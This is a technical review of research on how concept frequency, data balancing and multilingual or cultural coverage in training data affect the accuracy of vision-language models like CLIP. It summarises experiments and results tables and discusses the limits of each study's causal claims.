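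A small experiment on image generation comes closer to holding difficulty constant. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of 360 public figures, and six volunteers compared the results with real photographs. Portraits were more accurate for people whose names appeared more often in the training captions, again following a roughly log-linear trend. One person's face is presumably about as hard to generate as another's, so this is better evidence for an effect of frequency than a comparison between different kinds of object, such as finches and laptops. However, the experiment tested only generation, and recognition may work differently.

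### A test set of rare concepts

The researchers then built a test, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the least frequent concepts. The name refers to the long tail of the frequency distribution. The test has 130,000 photographs of things such as eggnog, letter openers and tropical kingbirds. The median concept has about 98 matching pairs in LAION-400M. To reduce overlap with existing training data, the researchers searched for pictures from after January 2023, then checked the labels by hand.

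All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on this set than on ImageNet, even though it has fewer classes. OpenAI's largest model fell from 75.5% to 45.3%. The best model, which was larger and trained on heavily filtered web data, fell only from 83.4% to 71.9%. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrows as models improve.

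This confirms that models trained with current methods do worse on rare concepts, but again it does not separate rarity from difficulty. A test set with many birds and aircraft would be hard for many models even if those subjects were common on the web. Researchers could separate rarity from difficulty by changing how often a model trains on rare concepts and measuring whether its accuracy changes accordingly.

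### Raising the share of rare concepts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, did roughly this. They used an image-only model to sort the training pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar images and merged clusters that were nearly alike. Some clusters held more than a million pictures and others fewer than a thousand. The researchers then chose how many pictures to draw from each one:

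$$S_i = T\,\frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}}$$

c_i is the size of cluster i, S_i is the number of pictures drawn from it, and T is the total. Each cluster keeps its natural share when α is 1, and all clusters contribute equally when α is 0. Liang and colleagues chose 0.2, which shrinks a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two clusters to about 4 to 1. When a small cluster has fewer than S_i pictures, some are repeated.

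They compared this balanced sampling with random sampling, using the same filtered web dataset, architecture and amount of training for both. Each method selected half as many images as the dataset contains, either once for the whole of training or again for every pass through the data.

| Sampling | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one selection | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| Random, new selection for each pass | 66.2% | 36.2% |
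| Balanced, one selection | 68.0% | 43.7% |
| Balanced, new selection for each pass | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Balancing raised accuracy on rare concepts by 8.2 points with one selection and 10.3 points with repeated selection. The corresponding gains on ImageNet were 3.5 and 3.0 points. The concepts were the same before and after, so their difficulty cannot explain the improvement. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that frequency has a causal effect.

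Shorter training runs with different values of α support the same conclusion. Accuracy on the rare concepts was 5.1% at α = 2, a setting that favours large clusters even more than the natural distribution does. It rose to 13.4% at α = 1 and 20.2% at α = 0.2, then fell slightly to 19.5% at α = 0.

Results on specialised tests suggest that balancing raised accuracy on some subjects and lowered it on others. With repeated selection, accuracy on 200 bird species was 65.2%, compared with 50.7% for a fixed random half. Accuracy on car models was 74.7%, compared with 83.7% for the random half. Cars are probably overrepresented on the web, so balanced sampling would have left the model with fewer of them, but Liang and colleagues did not count the cars in either version. The gain on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.9 points, was slightly smaller than the gain on ImageNet. Balancing the clusters seems to have helped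 with rare subjects but not especially with unfamiliar styles.

The experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of frequency. A cluster is a group of similar-looking pictures and need not correspond to one named concept. Balancing also removes repetitive pictures from large clusters, which could help training in general and so explain some of the gain on ImageNet. Random sampling can discard half the pictures in a small cluster, while balanced sampling keeps them all and repeats some. The result combines the benefits of more varied examples and more repetition.

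Liang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against caption counts for ImageNet alone, with its classes divided into 25 groups of 40. Accuracy still tended to rise with frequency, but some groups were far from the trend line, including a few whose classes appeared often in captions but had low accuracy. They left these exceptions for later work.

### Models with undisclosed training data

Companies keep the training data of most leading models private, including OpenAI's CLIP and Google's Gemini, so outsiders cannot count the concepts in it. Researchers can still test these models on concepts that are rare in public corpora. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP models all did worse on *Let It Wag!*, a test set of such concepts, than on ImageNet, which suggests that these concepts are rare in their private corpora too. But researchers cannot tell from a low score how many examples of a concept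 a private corpus contains.

Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* and used word frequency in Google Books as a substitute. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on videos of people showing emotions, with 45 videos for each of eleven emotions. The models did best on emotions with common names. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, Gemini scored 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. The correlation between word frequency and score was about 0.8 for both models in English, and 0.63 and 0.75 with Chinese word counts.

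This is much weaker evidence than a count of image-text pairs, because the words were counted in books rather than captions, the correlation rests on eleven points, and helplessness is surely harder to read from a face than happiness. Agarwal and colleagues call the word count a non-causal proxy. They add that models tend to mistake disappointment for sadness but seldom the reverse, whereas a simple resemblance between the two should cause errors in both directions. The asymmetry suggests a bias towards common answers, though the bias could arise at any stage of training.

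They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 videos, with equal numbers for each emotion. It then recognised the rare emotions better and spread its answers more evenly, so the model could learn these emotions. But because the experiment changed only the fine-tuning data, it can't show that scarcity in pre-training caused the original errors.

### Sorting test images by what the model has learned

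Counting concepts gives every picture of a dog the same number. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) instead gives each test image its own score. The researchers used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to encode the image and a sentence containing its correct label, such as "A photo of a dog", then measured the cosine similarity between the two encodings. A high score means that pre-training had already brought the two encodings close together, which the paper calls alignment.

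The images came from five collections used to test domain generalisation. In these tests, researchers fine-tune a model on some domains, such as photographs and clipart, then test it on another, such as sketches. The fine-tuning data excludes the test domain, but the pre-training data may include it, since LAION may hold millions of sketches.

Images with a score below 0.15 often had wrong labels, and many with a score above 0.4 contained the object's name as written text, so the researchers discarded both groups. They divided the rest at 0.21, where the accuracy of existing methods began to rise. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on each part.

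| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MIRO, which keeps the model's features close to CLIP's | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO with averaging of the model's weights | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood, which also stays close to CLIP | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

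The last row is a rough ceiling. CLIPood fell 6.3 points short of it on well-aligned images and 18.7 points short on poorly aligned ones. The worst results were on photographs from wildlife cameras. CLIP recognised 4.5% of the poorly aligned ones, the best method recognised 24.9%, and a model trained on images from the same cameras recognised 83.2%.

The researchers conclude that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP learned in pre-training and learn few new general features. The gap to the ceiling supports this, but the comparison with unmodified CLIP supports it less clearly. CLIPood outperformed unmodified CLIP by 5.7 points on well-aligned images and by 9.0 points on poorly aligned ones, so the model did learn something from fine-tuning about the images CLIP had handled poorly, though far too little to close the gap.

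Alignment measures the result of pre-training rather than its coverage. CLIP chooses its answers using the same similarity measure, so it is bound to do better on images with high scores. A low score may reflect a lack of similar training images, poor captions, or a small object surrounded by other things. The researchers found that larger objects tended to score higher in four of the five collections. They make no assumption about how alignment arose.

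They also tried a measure closer to coverage, the similarity between each test image and the nearest image in LAION-400M. It only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. One similar picture in the training data is apparently not enough, which fits the need for many examples and the finding that captions often fail to name what is in the picture. They might have found a stronger relation if they had counted all the similar, correctly captioned pictures.

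### New combinations of familiar objects

If a model needed training examples of every combination of concepts, the log-linear law would severely limit it, because there are vastly more combinations than concepts. Compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts, would avoid this problem.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for this ability in existing CLIP models. They used the same counting method and two tests in which a model must match photographs with captions. For each training corpus, they selected the test examples whose objects had all appeared in the corpus, but never all together in one image–text pair. These made up 17–44% of the captions and 89–98% of the images.

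When searching for an image from a caption, the models did about as well with new combinations as with familiar ones. They did slightly worse in the other direction. To predict success on a new combination, Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the counts of its objects:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k} f(o_i)\Big)^{1/k}$$

Here f(o_i) is the number of training pairs with object i, and k is the number of objects. If umbrellas appear a million times and accordions 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000. Success rose steadily with this mean for every model, then levelled off near 100%. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them. They recommend balancing how often objects occur, since the rarest object limits the result. This takes relatively few images, because adding 900 pictures of accordions raises the mean as much as adding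 9 million of umbrellas.

The evidence is less decisive than it seems. An image-caption pair counted as containing an object only if the object appeared in both the image and the caption, so a photograph of a dog on a surfboard captioned "My dog at the beach" would not count as an example of that combination. The very high share of "new" combinations among the images is largely due to captions leaving out background objects. A combination of three or more objects may also count as new even if every pair of those objects occurred together in training. In addition, a model can often find the right photograph by recognizing one distinctive object, without combining anything. The tests covered only objects, and Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP was much less reliable at combining a known object with a known style.

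### What recombination requires of a model

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) approached the same problem mathematically in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They asked how a model's encodings must be arranged for a simple classifier trained on some combinations to work on all of them. They required the classifier to be able to represent every combination, classify the unseen ones correctly, and give the same answers with the same confidence whichever valid set of combinations it was trained on.

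Under these conditions, they proved that the encoding of an image must be a sum with one part for each property:

$$z = u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{style}} + \dots$$

The direction that separates two objects must also be at right angles to the direction that separates two styles. The proof covers properties with two possible values and classifiers trained in the standard way.

An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model encodes a photographed cat as the point (0, 0), a photographed dog as (3, 0) and a sketched cat as (0, 2). Going from photograph to sketch adds (0, 2), so a sketched dog should be at (3, 2). A classifier trained on the first three images will place its boundary halfway between the cats and the dog, where the first coordinate is 1.5, so it will classify the sketched dog correctly.

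Now suppose that the sketched cat is at (−2, 2), so the change of style is no longer at right angles to the change of animal. The classifier's boundary is still at 1.5, but the sketched dog is now at (1, 2), on the cat side. The model therefore gets this new combination wrong, even though the encodings are still additive.

Uselis and colleagues then tested how well existing models fit this pattern, using image sets that systematically vary properties such as shape, colour and position. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, sums of separate parts explained about 40–60% of the relevant variation in the encodings, compared with 12–42% in a random baseline. The directions for different properties were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that fitted the pattern better were more accurate on combinations that the classifier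 had not trained on. DINO models learn without captions, so language isn't necessary for this structure.

The theory specifies what a model must have learned, but not which training data would teach it. In the experiments, a combination counted as "unseen" if it was missing from the classifier's training examples, though it may have appeared in the encoder's pre-training data. Requiring identical answers is also an idealisation, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model could handle many new combinations without fitting the pattern exactly. A partial fit is at least consistent with how CLIP recombines some things well and others poorly.

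### Actions and objects in video

Videos of everyday tasks are a harder test because they combine objects with actions. In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) studied EgoVLPv2, a model trained on EgoClip, a large set of first-person videos. They counted every verb, noun and verb-noun pair in EgoClip's descriptions, then tested the model on kitchen videos from another collection.

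The model found videos less reliably when the verb-noun pair was new. On a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards placing relevant videos near the top, it scored 24.3 for pairs that occurred in EgoClip, 14.9 for new pairs of familiar words, and 15.0 when the verb or the noun was itself new. In this test, whether both words were familiar made almost no difference when the pair was new. The new pairs may have been harder for other reasons, since unusual actions are not a random sample of kitchen work.

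Among verb-noun pairs that occurred in the training data, search worked better for the more frequent ones, even after Guo and Wray accounted for how common each word was. On one measure of text-to-video search, verb and noun frequencies together explained 7% of the variation in performance between pairs, and adding the frequency of the pair raised this to 20%. For video-to-text search, adding pair frequency raised the share explained by only one to three percentage points.

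This seems to conflict with the finding that the frequencies of single objects predict CLIP's success. The material may explain part of the difference. A surfboard looks much the same with or without a dog on it, but cutting an onion and cutting bread involve different movements, so a verb is harder to learn apart from its noun. The statistical tests also differ, as Wiedemer and colleagues showed that single-object counts predict success but did not check whether counts of combinations would improve the prediction.

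Better retrieval did not always mean better recognition of the action. Guo and Wray measured how strongly the model preferred a correct description, such as "cut onion", over one with the wrong noun ("cut tomato") or the wrong verb ("wash onion"). For more frequent pairs, the preference was somewhat stronger for the right noun but slightly weaker for the right verb. The benchmark gives partial credit for a matching noun with the wrong verb, so a model can score well without connecting the noun to the verb.

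A final experiment added a small component that adjusted each description's score according to how common its words and word pair were in EgoClip. With the true frequencies, the overall video-to-text score rose from 32.9 to 33.7. The score for familiar pairs rose by 1.0 point and the score for new pairs fell by 1.6, while the model's ability to tell the right verb or noun from the wrong one hardly changed. Shuffling the frequencies among the descriptions removed the gain. Favouring common actions can therefore raise a benchmark's overall score slightly while lowering the score for new combinations. The experiment changed only the scoring of an already trained model, so it does not show whether pre-training on more evenly distributed actions would teach the model to combine verbs and nouns better.

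## Widening geographic and cultural coverage

Stoves look different in different parts of the world, but a concept count puts every picture of a stove in the same category. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) show that web images of stoves with English captions look very different from those with captions in other languages. A training set could therefore contain a huge number of stove pictures but few of the kinds of stove people use in much of the world.

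Places and cultures are a useful test of the coverage explanation because the test images are ordinary photographs, with no unfamiliar style, of objects whose names are common in captions but whose local appearance is rare. If coverage matters, adding images from more places should help most with objects from those places. Most experiments add these images by including ones with captions in more languages, because a caption's language is an easy but imperfect way to tell where a picture comes from.

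### Where the images come from

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, estimated which countries the English-captioned images in Re-LAION, CC12M and DataComp-1B, another large web dataset, came from. They studied images of 20 common objects, such as houses, kitchens and wedding dresses. A language model found place names in the captions and matched them to countries, and a classifier discarded images that didn't show the object.

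The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images with an identifiable country, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The number of images from a country correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). South America's share was much larger, at 26.4%, among Spanish captions in Re-LAION.

These percentages leave out captions that gave no location, which were 55–58% of English captions and over 80% of those for kitchens. Tourists may be more likely to name a country than people photographing their own homes, so the true distribution could differ. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) also found a bias towards industrialised and English-speaking countries, using a simpler search for country names.

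More images from a country don't always mean better coverage of it. Basu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.54) between a country's number of images in Re-LAION and their visual variety. Norway had more images than Mexico, but its images were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

### Tests of geographic and cultural coverage

Four test sets recur in these studies:

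- Dollar Street has about 38,000 photographs of household items from homes in 63 countries, along with each household's monthly income.
- GeoDE has about 62,000 crowdsourced photographs of 40 kinds of object from six world regions.
- GLDv2, the Google Landmarks Dataset, supplies 1,542 test images of 884 landmarks in 84 countries.
- MaRVL contains concepts and images chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish.

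Label names can distort the results. Researchers match 96 of Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet class names, and the match is sometimes loose. A model might recognise an object but fail to connect it to the English label.

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced few-shot geolocalisation, a test that does not use object names. It trains a simple classifier on a frozen image encoder to predict a photograph's country from a few examples per country. The test shows whether the encoder captures visual differences between places, but a model could identify the country from a street sign or a plant without recognising the main object.

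### Removing the English filter

Many CLIP-style models train only on English captions. To measure the effect, Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images:

1. The English-only set kept the pairs with English captions.
2. The global set kept all pairs, with captions in their original languages.
3. The translated set had the same images as the global set, but with all captions in English, using machine translation where necessary.

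Every model had the same architecture and trained on 10 billion examples. The researchers trained three models on each set to measure random variation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for COCO, where it gives the percentage of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

| Test | English-only | Global | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
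| GLDv2 landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The model trained on the translated set beat the English-only model on all four culturally varied tests, but by less than 2 points on every test except landmarks. The English-only model sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower. On ImageNet and COCO, whose images come mostly from Western countries, the model trained on the translated set scored 2.1 and 5.3 points lower than the English-only model.

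The English-only set is part of the global one, so the English-only model probably trained on each image more often. Repetition can't explain the whole pattern, though, because it should have hurt that model on ImageNet and COCO too.

Adding images without translating their captions helped much less. On Dollar Street and GeoDE, the global set's lead over the English-only set was within the margin of error. The test labels were in English, so a model that had learned an object's local name could still miss the right answer. Translation gave no advantage in geolocalisation, where label names don't matter. With 25 examples per country from GeoDE, accuracy was 23.2% for the English-only set, 37.1% for the global set and 36.5% for the translated set. The wider range of images had clearly changed what the encoder learned, although the difference barely appeared in the object tests.

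The gains on Dollar Street were largest for poorer households. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from households with incomes up to $200 a month, compared with 62.4% from the richest group. The translated set narrowed this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. Accuracy rose in Africa and South America and fell in Europe and North America. On MaRVL, it improved for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but hardly changed for Tamil and Swahili.

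### Translating captions before filtering

Dataset builders usually filter web data by scoring how well each caption matches its image. Filtering models trained mostly on English tend to give captions in other languages low scores, so they can discard good pairs because the caption isn't in English. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by translating all the captions in a 128-million-pair web crawl into English before filtering.

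English captions made up only about a third of the crawl but most of the best-scoring pairs. After translation, most of the best-scoring pairs had captions originally in other languages. The researchers then trained the same CLIP architecture for the same number of steps on several selections of the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the GeoDE column shows the region with the lowest accuracy.

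| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | Shifted versions of ImageNet | GeoDE | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3 | 23.6 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| All languages, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6 | 26.0 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| Same pairs as above, captions then translated | 25.6 million | 30.4 | 25.2 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| All captions translated, then filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9 | 27.5 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
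| Second and fourth selections combined | 51.2 million | 33.6 | 28.0 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

The third row separates the effect of translation from the effect of image choice. Translating the captions of a fixed set of images lowered every score, probably because the translation model handles fragmented web captions badly. Translating before filtering raised every score because it changed which pairs the filter kept. About a third of the selected images were different, and they helped more than the translation errors hurt.

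The new pairs also brought new captions, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the images. Nguyen and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell from an image alone whether its caption was originally in English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that the English and non-English captions covered different content, even after both had gone through the same translation model.

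On GeoDE, translating before filtering raised accuracy in every region, with the largest gain in Africa (5.5 points) and the second largest in Europe. Better coverage of African scenes may not explain the gain in Africa, because African languages made up only a small part of the training set, though some pictures from Africa may have had captions in European languages. The model may also have improved in general, since its ImageNet accuracy rose.

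That rise seems to contradict Pouget and colleagues, whose global data lowered ImageNet accuracy. Filtering alone doesn't explain the difference, because they found the same loss after a quality filter removed about 60% of their pairs. The supply of English data may explain it. Pouget and colleagues could draw on Google's vast collection, whereas the English-only set in the smaller study had 16 million pairs, which the model went through eight times. Non-English pairs probably help more when the alternative is repeating the same English ones.

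Adding languages to the training data won't fill every gap in coverage. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested a model from Nguyen and colleagues, trained on captions from many languages, on kinds of reasoning that captions seldom express. The model did worse than one trained on LAION's English captions. The paper takes this as evidence that speakers of all languages leave out the same information, though the LAION model may also have had more training data.

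### Japanese captions from Japanese and English websites

Captions in a region's language can still describe another region's culture. *WAON* (Sugiura, Kurita et al., 2025) compared three sets of image-text pairs with Japanese captions. Two came from Japanese websites, and the third used English web captions translated into Japanese. Each set had 10 million pairs that had passed the same filter. The researchers fine-tuned SigLIP 2 and OpenAI's CLIP on each set for the same number of steps.

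They then tested the models on 374 classes connected with Japanese culture, such as Tokyo Tower and Shiba Inu, and on ImageNet with Japanese labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning data | SigLIP 2, Japanese culture | SigLIP 2, ImageNet | CLIP, Japanese culture | CLIP, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 48.1 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| WAON, from Japanese websites | 91.6 | 47.9 | 70.2 | 23.2 |
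| Japanese part of Re-LAION | 90.6 | 46.3 | 65.2 | 19.7 |
| English captions translated into Japanese | 85.7 | 49.5 | 40.1 | 29.0 |

The translated data gave the worst results on Japanese culture and the best on ImageNet. The difference in content explains this reversal, since poor translation should have lowered both scores. Sugiura and colleagues counted how many captions mentioned each class in the Japanese test. The median was 608 for WAON, 820 for the Japanese part of Re-LAION and 67 for the translated captions.

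This is some of the clearest evidence that cultural coverage matters, because the language, filter, dataset size and amount of training were all the same. However, it comes from fine-tuning, and the same data could have a larger or smaller effect in pre-training. The counts also don't fully explain the results, since WAON did slightly better than the Japanese part of Re-LAION with fewer mentions.

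### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

Another way to cover rare places is to collect far more of the web. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 100 billion image-text pairs in many languages, without filtering for language or quality. They also drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Each model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so it went through the 1 billion subset 100 times, the 10 billion subset ten times or the full collection once. The experiment therefore compares new examples with repeated ones for the same amount of computation.

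The table shows the largest model's results, in per cent. The last two rows come from a multilingual test and average the results for finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
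| GLDv2, naming landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street, predicting the country | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| GeoDE, predicting the country | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Matching images and captions, seven low-resource languages | 13.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| Matching images and captions, other languages | 46.6 | 56.9 | 58.2 |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs produced a statistically significant gain on the cultural tests (p = 0.002) but not on the Western-centred tests as a group (p = 0.9). Most of the cultural gain came from predicting which country an image was from. Accuracy in naming objects rose by 1.2 points on Dollar Street and 0.1 on GeoDE, compared with 0.7 on ImageNet.

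The largest model's accuracy on the poorest households' belongings barely rose, from 33.9% to 34.1%, and the gap between the poorest and richest groups stayed above 32 points. Wang and colleagues also connected mid-sized versions of their encoders to a language model and found no consistent benefit from the larger collection.

Going from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs raised the average by 2.8 points for low-resource languages, which have little text online and here included Telugu, Swahili and Maori, compared with 1.3 points for the others. The largest model's success rate at finding captions rose from 26.9% to 34.7% for Telugu but stayed at about 1% for Maori, which accounts for 0.001% of the pages. The result for such a small share fits the log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy, in which rare items need many times more data for each gain.

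Changing the proportions of the training data worked better than collecting more of it. The seven languages together made up 0.8% of the data, and Wang and colleagues raised each one to 1%. A mid-sized model trained on 10 billion pairs in the new proportions averaged 28.0% on these languages, compared with 25.0% for the same model trained on 100 billion pairs in their natural proportions. Its scores on the Western-centred tests fell by only about a point.

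### What quality filters remove

Wang and colleagues also compared three sets of 5 billion image-text pairs. One was a random sample of English pairs, and another contained English pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly. For the third, they used a classifier trained on their own web data to pick pairs whose text matched the image. The table gives results in per cent for mid-sized models after 30 billion training examples.

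| Selection | ImageNet | COCO, finding the caption | Dollar Street, naming objects | GLDv2 landmarks | GeoDE, predicting the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random English pairs | 75.7 | 63.0 | 50.6 | 55.8 | 31.2 |
| CLIP filter | 76.1 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.6 | 21.8 |
| Classifier filter | 73.6 | 63.8 | 52.9 | 29.8 | 13.2 |

Both filters sharply reduced the model's ability to tell countries apart. The classifier filter also cut landmark accuracy by 26 points, but it made the model better at naming household objects. One possible reason is that a filter rejects captions with unfamiliar names, such as that of a small temple, but keeps captions with ordinary words like "stove". Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

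The strength of the filter may also matter. These two filters kept 5% of 100 billion pairs. Pouget and colleagues kept about 40% of theirs, and their translated global data still beat English-only data on Dollar Street, GLDv2 and GeoDE. The filtering models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from strictness.

### Average accuracy and coverage

With a fixed training budget, each added image-text pair from an under-represented place displaces another pair, as also happens when researchers mix web sources. Pouget and colleagues measured this tradeoff by varying the proportions of English-only and translated global data.

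| Training | ImageNet | GLDv2 landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| English-only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| Five parts English-only to one part global | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Equal parts | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| One part English-only to five parts global | 68.9% | 49.7% |
| Global first, then English-only for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |

A small share of global data improved landmark recognition with almost no loss in ImageNet performance. Finishing training on English data achieved nearly the same result and can take much less compute, because it can start from an existing global model. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model for Southeast Asian languages. Regional data improved the model's multilingual retrieval, while CC12M helped preserve its broader visual recognition.

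Training on more examples can remove the drop in ImageNet accuracy caused by switching to worldwide data. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) describes models trained on captions in over 300 languages, with examples of common concepts capped separately for each language. In a large model (ViT-H/14), replacing English data with worldwide data lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 79.5% when the number of training examples stayed the same. With 2.3 times as many examples, enough to keep the amount of English data roughly constant, accuracy rose to 81.3%. A smaller model (ViT-L/14) still lost 0.7 points with the extra examples. The comparison includes no English-only model trained on as many examples, so the longer training may account for part of the larger model's gain.

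Training on worldwide rather than English data raised the larger model's landmark accuracy from 52.8% to 65.8% with the same number of examples, and to 69.0% with more. On Dollar Street, accuracy stayed at 37.2% with the same number of examples and rose to 37.9% with more. Landmarks have distinctive names that local websites repeat, but people seldom publish captioned photographs of their own stoves, especially in the poorest households. Removing a language filter can't add photographs that aren't online, so better coverage of these homes may require people to photograph them, as the makers of Dollar Street did.
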